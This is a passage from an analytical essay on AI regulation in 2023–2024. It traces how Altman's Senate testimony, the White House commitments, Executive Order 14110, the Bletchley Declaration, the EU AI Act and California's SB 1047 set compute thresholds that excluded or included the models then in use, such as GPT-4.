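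Hawley then asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, mainly to draw attention to the problem. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, had no plans to start in the next six months and saw nothing that would make training it too dangerous. Although alarmed about AI, Blumenthal and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, dismissed a pause as unwise or unrealistic.

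### Where Altman put the threshold after the hearing

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out in full their case for regulating only future systems, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and proposed an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and audit the most powerful projects and restrict their release. Under the heading "What's not in scope", they asked governments to let companies and open-source projects build models below "a significant capability threshold" without burdens such as licences or audits. They said the risks of current AI needed attention, but judged them "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and thought society's likely ways of handling them seemed appropriate.

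The comparison with the internet is hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony. When Durbin said he was unhappy with the results of leaving online platforms alone, Altman had replied, "Me, either." He had also told Klobuchar that ChatGPT was different from social media and needed a different response. To a senator who thought Congress had failed to regulate the internet, a risk of the same size would be a reason to act. Altman's message on audits had also changed. He had told Blumenthal that independent audits of current models were "very important", but he and his colleagues now listed audits among the burdens that models below the threshold should not face. He may have meant voluntary audits in the first case and compulsory ones in the second, but he had not made that distinction to the subcommittee.

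Later in 2023, Altman described a higher threshold for regulation. NDTV's *I Also Worry* reports that, in a speech in Taipei before Britain's AI summit that November, he said OpenAI had called for regulation "only of the most powerful systems". His examples were models with "10,000 times the power of GPT4" or as smart as human civilization, which "probably deserve some regulation". He did not define power. If he meant training computation, and if that grew by a factor of 2.8 to 10 a year, as Amodei's figures imply, a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's power would arrive roughly four to nine years after GPT-4. A law that covered only models above that threshold would probably have taken effect too late to address the biological risk that Amodei expected within two to three years.

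In November, at an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco, Altman said that AI did not need heavy regulation then "or probably for the next couple generations", according to Bloomberg News' *Altman Says 'Heavy Regulation' on AI Not Needed Yet, But Will Be* (2023). He said collective supervision might make sense once a model could match the output of a whole company, country or world. Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, adds that he called current tools "not that powerful". Altman also said that it was hard to argue for regulating AI later without seeming to tell policymakers to ignore present harms, and that he did not want rules that favoured leaders like OpenAI.

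These were loose remarks on stage, and Altman ruled out only *heavy* regulation of current models. In Taipei he had also said that he worried about too little regulation. But in May he had named persuasion and help with biological weapons as abilities that might require a licence, and by November he was talking about a model that could do the work of a whole company. Each change left OpenAI's products further outside the strictest rules. That is consistent with OpenAI protecting its products, but Altman could have said the same things if he sincerely thought GPT-4 was fairly harmless.

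In July 2023, Meta made its Llama 2 model free to download, and Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, defended the release on BBC radio. Taylor's *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually...* (2023) quotes him calling such models "quite stupid" and "great gigantic auto-fill tools". He also said that many warnings of existential threats concerned models that did not yet exist. Fortune (2023) later described his approach as playing down both the risks and the capabilities of AI.

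Clegg and Altman both compared language models to autocomplete and said the gravest danger was still to come. Altman cited that danger in asking for a regulator, whereas Clegg defended giving Llama 2 away on the grounds that current models were weak. Clegg's argument held only if the models stayed weak, because Meta could not recall Llama 2 from people who had downloaded it. His version of the message was also the most likely to make regulation seem less urgent, since he said little about how soon stronger models would come.

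### The case for licensing only future models

The best argument for Altman's position is that a licence is meant to prevent harm that can't be remedied afterwards. If a chatbot invents a polling place, officials can correct the error, and courts can compensate people who suffer from bad advice or discrimination, but nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe on the scale Kennedy described. Making developers get permission in advance is slow and expensive, so it makes most sense where a single failure could be irreversible.

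Altman wrote in his answers to the senators that many existing laws already covered lesser harms from OpenAI's products, and that authorities in medicine, education and employment had begun to adapt their rules. Montgomery gave the example of a company that discriminates in lending or hiring, which is responsible today whether a person or an AI tool made the decision. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever added that holding weaker technology to the same standards as the most dangerous systems would "water down the focus" on those systems. Blumenthal, who had long experience in law enforcement, warned that companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. His warning gives their argument some support, because an agency that had to license every chatbot would run short of both sooner.

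Altman told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that OpenAI could bear costs that a smaller company could not. Marcus agreed and warned of a form of regulatory capture in which a badly designed system would keep out "the little players" while achieving nothing.

The state of existing law weakens the first half of this case. Marcus said that it was written long before modern AI and had gaps. Courts have no settled way, for instance, to deal with somebody who produces billions of pieces of misinformation, and a lawsuit can take a decade. Hawley pointed out that no federal statute guaranteed that people harmed by generative AI could sue. Even Altman, who would rely on existing law to handle present harms, said the question was beyond his legal expertise when Graham asked whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI.

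Protecting small developers is a sound reason to set a high licensing threshold, but it does not justify exempting GPT-4, the best model then on sale. Altman told Booker that only a small number of companies could train the leading models, because of the resources required. A licence requirement starting at GPT-4's level would have applied to those companies and to almost no start-ups or academic researchers. As costs fell, smaller developers would have reached that level too, but lawmakers could then have raised the threshold.

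### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page outline for a law, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. The text from Blumenthal's office calls for an independent body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)". To get a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release, control its data and report serious incidents. Since the proposal covers a model that was already in use, Altman's division between present and future models seems not to have persuaded the two senators. WIRED, in *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), also interpreted the proposal as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies.

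Most of the framework's main provisions had come up at the May hearing.

| Framework, September 2023 | May hearing |
|---|---|
| Licences for developers of models such as GPT-4 | Altman, Graham, Marcus and Welch supported licences; Altman told Hirono that they were not for current abilities |
| Licences for models in high-risk uses, such as facial recognition | Montgomery wanted the strictest rules for high-risk uses, but from existing regulators |
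| A right for harmed people to sue AI companies, with no protection under Section 230 | Hawley proposed both; Altman thought people could already sue but welcomed clearer laws |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for the new body's staff | Hawley and Marcus warned of regulatory capture |
| Notice to users that they are dealing with AI | Altman and Montgomery both asked for it |

Altman may well have influenced the choice of licensing. In May, Blumenthal named transparency, accountability and limits on use as his starting principles, and his opening statement did not mention licences. By September, licensing came first in the framework. In between, Altman had recommended it to both sponsors, and *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review 09/01/2023—09/08/2023* (2023), which announced the framework, named him first among the industry leaders who had testified. But Marcus and Graham had also argued for licences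 in May, and the subcommittee had heard Amodei and others in July. Altman's support probably mattered most because it is politically easier to propose licences for an industry when its most prominent executive has asked for them.

The senators rejected his advice on scope. He had told them in person and in writing that licences should be for future models, but their framework named his current model, GPT-4, as an example of one that should need a licence. They may have chosen GPT-4 because it was well known, and a bill would have needed a more exact definition. But they also asked Congress to prohibit harms "already emerging" from AI, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference. Nothing in the framework suggests that they thought GPT-4 too weak to regulate.

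Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, called the framework "a strong and positive step", as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). His praise is slight evidence against the view that companies mainly wanted to protect their current products, though Microsoft risked little by praising an outline with no legal force. Anna Lenhart, who once led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, told WIRED that she welcomed the framework but could not see how one body would gather the expertise to oversee AI in cars, health care and housing.

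Blumenthal considered regulation urgent. According to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, his office's account of a follow-up hearing on 12 September, he said, "there will be regulation. The only question is how soon and what?" He hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023). The White House had meanwhile obtained voluntary commitments from the leading companies. A year later, AGORA's collection of AI laws and proposals still listed the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* as proposed and not enacted.

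Altman's reassurances about current models probably did not cause that delay, because the two senators best placed to write a law had ignored them. Durbin had offered a more ordinary explanation at the May hearing, before any witness spoke. He said the Senate's founders had designed it to "slow things down".

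## July 2023 to mid-2024: rules written for models stronger than those in use

On 21 July 2023, while senators were still holding hearings, the White House announced that it had obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that these seven included most of the companies able to build a model as good as the best then available.

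### The scope of the White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which gives the full text of the commitments, says that those mentioning particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists released models that a new one would have to surpass: GPT-4, Titan, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. This limit excluded every model in use on the day of the announcement.

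Five of the eight commitments contain the limit. For models in scope, the companies promised to red-team them (have testers attack them to find dangerous behaviour) and to protect unreleased weights, a model's learned parameters. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each model can and cannot do. The other three commitments apply regardless of a model's power and cover sharing information, studying AI's effects on society and using AI against problems such as cancer.

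The limit makes sense for testing before release, because GPT-4 had already been released. It makes less sense for weights. The promise to guard unreleased weights did not cover GPT-4's, although OpenAI had kept them secret and a thief could have used them. Fist pointed out that companies had a financial reason to guard weights anyway, since a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The limit is hardest to defend for images. Altman had recommended labels to Senator Hirono in May as a remedy for faked pictures that were already spreading, but in July OpenAI and the others promised labels only for image generators stronger than those already released.

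The word "current" is ambiguous too. If it meant July 2023, every later model better than GPT-4 would be in scope, and the gap between the models covered and the models in use would close as older ones were retired. If it meant the date of each new release, only models that surpassed the existing frontier would be in scope. A company slightly behind the leader could then keep releasing models without the five commitments applying to any of them.

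The limit closely matches Altman's written advice to senators a month earlier that licences should be for future models. Blumenthal and Hawley could ignore that advice when they named GPT-4 in their framework, but the White House needed the companies' consent to the limit, whoever proposed it.

The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments could become either a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

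### The Frontier Model Forum's two definitions

Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices. Their joint statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined frontier models as large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Membership was open to organizations that "develop and deploy frontier models". Taken literally, the definition disqualified the founders, because any model they had deployed was an existing model and so could not exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models.

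The founders presumably meant companies working on the next record-breaking model, and no legal duty depended on the wording. But they also planned to share knowledge with policymakers, who were looking for terms to use. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...*, described the Frontier Model Forum as possibly the industry's first real lobby, formed to help craft new regulations and policies. The Forum now describes itself as a non-profit that does not lobby.

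The Forum has also changed its definition of "frontier AI", which now refers to the general-purpose models that make up the state of the art. For membership, a frontier model is one that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore qualify even if a rival released a better model last month. The Forum says it wanted to admit more organizations that could contribute to its work, so the new definition is not evidence that its members came to favour regulating present models.

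### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, an existing law, so it did not need a vote in Congress. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing powerful "dual-use foundation models" or intended to (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to describe their training plans, protection against theft and red-teaming results. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself.

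The order did not require pre-release approval, so a company that reported alarming results could still release its model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) nevertheless suggests that having to report would strongly push companies to test and secure their models.

The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define which models the duty covered and to update the definition regularly. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describe the order's thresholds as "designed to capture future models". By July 2024, nine months after the order, no developer had officially reported a model above 10<sup>26</sup>. Seven weeks before the order, Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licences for models such as GPT-4. The administration chose a lighter duty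 and a narrower scope.

For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousand times lower. It was probably lower because a specialized model can become dangerous in its own field with much less training than a general one. GPT-4's training used about 200 times as many operations as this threshold, but the threshold didn't apply because the training data were mostly not biological. By July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, researchers had estimated that one model met the biological threshold. The drafters were therefore willing to set a threshold near the level of existing models when they had a specific danger in mind.

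The order also required anyone who owned or was building a computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second to report its location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster performs 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under 12 days. Reaching that speed would take about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips, based on Heim and Koessler's figure of 312 trillion operations a second per chip. Officials would thus have learned where someone could train a covered model quickly, even if nobody had yet announced one.

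### "Match or exceed" at Bletchley

Later the same week, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) identifies particular safety risks in highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and in specialized AI with similarly harmful abilities.

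This wording closely resembles the Forum's definition from July. Both texts mention models that can perform "a wide variety of tasks" and compare a model's capabilities with those "present in" the most advanced ones. The important difference is that the governments wrote "match or exceed" where the companies had written only "exceed". The resemblance suggests the diplomats adapted the companies' definition or drew on the same source. If they did adapt it, the companies influenced the vocabulary but failed to keep current models out of the governments' definition.

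Governments could define frontier AI broadly because the declaration imposes no duties on its developers. It assigns them "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about their plans. The United States endorsed this definition within days of issuing an order whose main threshold no known model reached. Its officials evidently thought GPT-4 was capable enough to discuss as a safety risk, but they did not make OpenAI file reports on it.

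### The EU's lower threshold and the campaign against it

The European Parliament's version of the AI Act, from June 2023, contained duties for all foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. That autumn, the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to remove these duties. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), objections to any regulation of foundation models were so strong at a Council working group meeting on 9 November that Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early.

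The three governments then wrote a joint paper. Table.Media, which obtained it, reported that they rejected statutory rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for an interim period. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI systems and not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Under their proposal, the law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model underneath it (Fortune, 2023).

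Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, which both developed foundation models, had argued against regulating such models, TIME reported. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and a former French digital minister, led its lobbying. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole German cabinet at a retreat in August 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying. After an October summit with industry, Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI".

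Observers disagreed about who was behind the change. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blamed the large American companies and calculated that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Fortune wrote that the French and German motives were "likely a lot closer to home". The meetings show that industry had access to officials, but not that it persuaded them, and Fortune's account better explains why France and Germany, home to Mistral and Aleph Alpha, joined in.

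The most serious attempt to remove foundation models from the Act relied on the argument that risk comes from applications, which OpenAI had made for GPT-3 in 2022. That argument would exempt a very powerful model as readily as a weak one, so the attempt owed little to the claim that today's models are limited.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, quickly objected that the proposed codes included no outside checks or penalties. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government against dropping foundation models from the law.

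Negotiators reached a deal in December after a 36-hour meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory considered the three governments "largely successful", but they did not get what their paper asked for. The Act imposes documentation, transparency and copyright duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Like Parliament's version, the compromise included binding rules, but it reserved the heaviest ones for the strongest models.

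Some models already in use had crossed the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10<sup>25</sup> operations. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model whose developer had officially reported crossing it, Inflection-2. Outside estimates put others above it, including GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that estimates how much computation developers use, puts Mistral Large, from early 2024, at about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, though the estimate is rough enough that the true figure could be below the threshold.

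The Act uses computation only as a shortcut for testing whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, the standard also used at Bletchley. A provider whose model crosses the computation threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that has not crossed it. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the set of covered models may change as technology advances and society adapts. Heim and Koessler infer that the threshold should rise with the frontier. If it did, GPT-4 would be covered at first and eventually fall out of scope.

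The Act's timetable weakened its effect on the models of 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for classifying general-purpose models applied only from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. GPT-4 was almost two and a half years old before the classification rules applied to it. Lawmakers had set the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> at the frontier, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it, and the largest had used 46 times that much computation.

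| Instrument | Date | Threshold | Known models covered on that date | Binding? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | More powerful overall than any released model | None | No | No end date; meant to last until regulation replaced them |
| Frontier Model Forum definition | 26 July 2023 | Exceeds the most advanced existing models | None | No | The Forum adopted a definition that includes the state of the art |
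| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; over 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models | None known at 10<sup>26</sup>; one biological model by a July 2024 estimate | Yes, for reporting | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | The best then in use, such as GPT-4 | No | New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
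| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models; presumed over 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Inflection-2 as reported; GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2.5 and perhaps a handful more by estimate | Yes | Classification rules applied from August 2025; threshold still 10<sup>25</sup> in July 2026 |

### How far ahead the thresholds were

Models could reach a threshold above every existing model in months or in decades, and that difference matters more than whether a rule is described as covering "future" models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. The number of years needed to reach a threshold is the logarithm of the required multiple divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

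The executive order's main threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, was five times the computation used to train GPT-4. If training computation grew four- to fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a model would cross the threshold between March and May 2024, only five to seven months after Biden signed the order.

Altman said models with "10,000 times the power of GPT4" probably deserved some regulation, which implies a much longer wait. If "power" means training computation, the threshold would be 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations.

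| Threshold | Multiple of GPT-4 | At fourfold growth | At fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.5 | Already passed | Already passed |
| Executive order, 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 | 1.2 years (May 2024) | 1.0 year (March 2024) |
| Altman's example, 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 10,000 | 6.6 years (late 2029) | 5.7 years (late 2028) |

"Power" could also mean ability. If algorithms double in efficiency each year, as Amodei estimated, effective growth would be eight- to tenfold a year. A model 10,000 times as powerful as GPT-4 would then arrive 4.0 to 4.4 years after GPT-4, between March and August 2027. Even at this faster rate, there would have been at least three years without regulation after Altman spoke in late 2023.

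The first model estimated to have crossed 10<sup>26</sup> operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It came 23 months after GPT-4, nine to eleven months later than the trend implied. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, close to the 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> that fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 predicts for that month. The growth rate was therefore about right, and the crossing came late because developers build very large models in occasional jumps.

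Few others had clearly followed by mid-2025. Epoch AI gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and a rough estimate of only 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In a 2026 summary, it listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, as the largest known training run. That is 25 times GPT-4's total, so a model 10,000 times as large as GPT-4 would need another 400-fold increase. Developers often keep these totals secret, so larger runs may have gone unreported. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still put growth at fivefold a year.

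President Trump revoked the executive order a month before Grok-3's release, just as models were beginning to reach the order's main threshold. xAI must have been training Grok-3 while the order was in force, so the order may have required it to report its plans to the government.

The calculation also shows why a fixed number is safer for the public than a phrase such as "more powerful than any released model". A fixed number will in time cover many models, whereas the phrase can be read as always referring to the next release. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold.

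### Other reasons for a high threshold

Lawmakers could have chosen high computation thresholds partly for administrative reasons, without believing that current models were weak. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate its training computation before training begins, and that a cloud company can help verify the total without revealing trade secrets. Tests of ability are harder to run and come later. These are good reasons to count operations, but they don't explain why lawmakers chose 10<sup>26</sup>, because 10<sup>25</sup> is equally easy to count. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American threshold "arbitrary" and notes that most well-known commercial models have no published figure for training computation.

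A better administrative argument for the higher American threshold is the number of models to supervise. Reading one company's reports on a new model takes expert staff, and the 33 models above the EU's threshold by mid-2025 would have required far more work than the one or two above the American threshold. In October 2023, though, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would have covered very few models, and the Secretary of Commerce could have raised it later.

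Sparing small firms is a weaker reason for the higher threshold, because the EU's lower threshold spared them too. The European Commission wrote in 2024 that only "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. Raising the threshold tenfold mainly spared large companies such as OpenAI and Google, which were then selling models that fell between the two thresholds.

Academic advice also focused on future models. Commenting on the July commitments, Fist agreed that models beyond the frontier were important to regulate and cited a recent white paper on the subject, two of whose authors were from CNAS. Heim and Koessler call models above the frontier the most important to include, because they may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. People without a product to protect could therefore hold this view.

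But these researchers did not argue that existing models should be exempt. Fist warned that the commitments would not apply to any model only as capable as GPT-4. Heim and Koessler thought it could be reasonable to cover models at the frontier, as the EU did, since these might already show warning signs. They also noted that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in computation would. By that estimate, an improved model of GPT-4's size could match an unimproved one trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They suggested that regulators could allow a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements of this kind. Dividing the American threshold by ten gives the EU's.

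Heim and Koessler also say that a regulator should choose 10<sup>26</sup> only if it believes that no current model has worrying abilities, even after such improvements. In 2023 the evidence for that belief came largely from the developers, some of whom had reported that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Heim and Koessler observe that governments might want to verify this. But the executive order did not require OpenAI to report its test results for GPT-4, because the model was below the threshold.

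## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the dispute over regulating models that did not yet exist

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It used the same computation threshold as President Biden's order but attached much heavier duties to it. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It would have been the first law of its kind in the country, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*

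### What the bill required

The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, as well as very large modifications of such models. From 2027, a state agency could change the number of operations but not lower the $100 million floor.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire outside auditors every year from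 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill required no licence, so it was milder than what Altman had recommended to the US Senate. It was stricter than Biden's order, which only required reports.

### Wiener's case for restraint

In May 2024, critics were telling developers that SB 1047 threatened start-ups and open-source software. Wiener (2024) replied in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the bill applied only to models "more capable than any model currently released". He wrote that the most powerful models at the time lacked the hazardous capabilities in question, that the next generation "probably won't" have them either, and that "thankfully we have a bit of time".

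Wiener was giving the same two-part message as the lab leaders, and he used the first half to show how little he was asking for. But he then had to explain why a law was needed that year if the next generation of models would probably be harmless. He answered that competition would press companies to cut corners, that Congress had not acted, and that the tests leading developers already ran would largely satisfy the bill. He also wrote that future models could show these dangers "very soon", which fits poorly with having a bit of time.

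The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) took a similar view in June, after the state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. Its analysts described the covered models as "not yet known to exist" and estimated that they would need about ten times as much computation as any current model. They thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, the model used in ChatGPT, could cause a critical harm, but cited no test results for this judgement. They relied on an investment fund's blog post for the size of existing models and on leaked specifications for details of GPT-4's training, which suggests that the companies had published little.

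The analysts also admitted that the threshold might prove wrong, since a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations might one day be dangerous and one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> might be harmless. Wiener had written in a May letter that the bill also covered models with capabilities similar to those of a 10<sup>26</sup> model. The committee's version covered only models that crossed both the computation and cost thresholds. The change gave small developers more certainty, but a cheaper model could now become as capable as a covered one and stay exempt.

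### What the companies said

In letters sent on 21 August, two frontier labs reached opposite conclusions about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose it (OpenAI, 2024). He supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely but argued that only the federal government should regulate them, because weapons risks were a matter of national security and a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation. He did not say whether present models were dangerous or when future ones might be. He suggested that states deal with problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, which AI was already causing.

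OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told the Senate. As he had advised, SB 1047 applied only to models more powerful than those on sale, and it required less of their developers than a licence would. Altman had been speaking about federal law, so OpenAI could oppose a state law without contradicting him. But the three federal bills that Kwon endorsed would, by his own description, support a government safety institute, research computing and AI education, none of which requires a company to test a model. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to who would enforce the rules.

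Anthropic (2024) had been more specific about timing in a July letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, writing that current systems were "in most cases not yet capable" of catastrophic harm but that there was "a strong likelihood" they would be in the near future. It refused to support the bill as it stood, mainly because the state could penalize a company for an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own plans, publish them and describe them honestly, and to face liability if a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe.

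Wiener accepted part of this.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Amended bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Restrict enforcement before harm to false statements, missing plans and imminent dangers | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm |
| Make the quality of a company's plan count in deciding its liability | Adopted |
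| Drop the duty of cloud providers to check their customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Kept at 72 hours |

Anthropic's influence is visible in the bill's text, though it affected how the bill would be enforced and not which models it covered. Anthropic had a fair argument for flexibility, because its own safety policy was less than a year old and applying it to a product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. But liability is a weak deterrent to a catastrophe, because the damage may exceed what the company could pay. The change also suited Anthropic commercially, because Anthropic would have been one of the few companies the state could penalize.

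In his August letter to Newsom, Amodei wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added, "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He expected the potential for serious misuse in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. He therefore drew a conclusion about urgency that OpenAI avoided in its letter. Both companies preferred federal law in principle, but only Anthropic said what should happen if Congress did not pass one.

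Google and Meta both sent Wiener letters of concern, according to Cyprus Mail (2024). Meta's Rob Sherman said that the company shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his objections to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI all complained that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of the harms people cause by using them. OpenAI had made much the same argument about GPT-3 in Brussels, and the argument does not depend on how strong a model is.

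Elon Musk backed the bill, as did Anthropic and the Los Angeles Times editorial board, according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*. The March 2023 letter calling for a pause, which Musk signed, had described the models of the day in more alarming terms than either Anthropic or OpenAI used. It described them as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and warned of losing control of civilization. The law would have applied to Musk's own company, xAI, probably starting with Grok-3, which counts against the cynical view that he wanted to slow his competitors. Fortune (2024) reported that Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, ran the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill.

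A company's official position did not always reflect the views of its staff. More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed an open letter to Newsom in which they supported the bill and warned of "severe risks" from powerful models.

### LeCun's argument that the fears were premature

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, attacked the bill's premise more directly than Meta did. According to VentureBeat, he consistently argued that fears of an existential threat are premature and could harm open research. He thought existing systems were too far from dangerous to justify rules on research and development. The Nation (2024) reported that in June he asked whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry".

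LeCun and Wiener agreed that present models could not cause a catastrophe. They disagreed about how quickly AI would improve and how long lawmakers needed to prepare, so the weakness of present models was not enough to show that the bill was premature. LeCun also needed to show that dangerous models were many years away. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, who had left Google to speak more freely about such dangers, backed the bill because he thought they might come soon.

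LeCun's two claims are also in tension. A law that covers no existing model places little burden on developers until someone builds one it does cover, so if such models were far off, the law could hardly destroy an industry in the meantime. His argument about open research was stronger. A developer who gives a model away cannot control what others do with it, so a company planning a large open model might abandon it years before release for fear of liability. The bill reduced this problem by limiting the shutdown duty to models a developer still controlled, but it still required developers to assess how others might modify their models.

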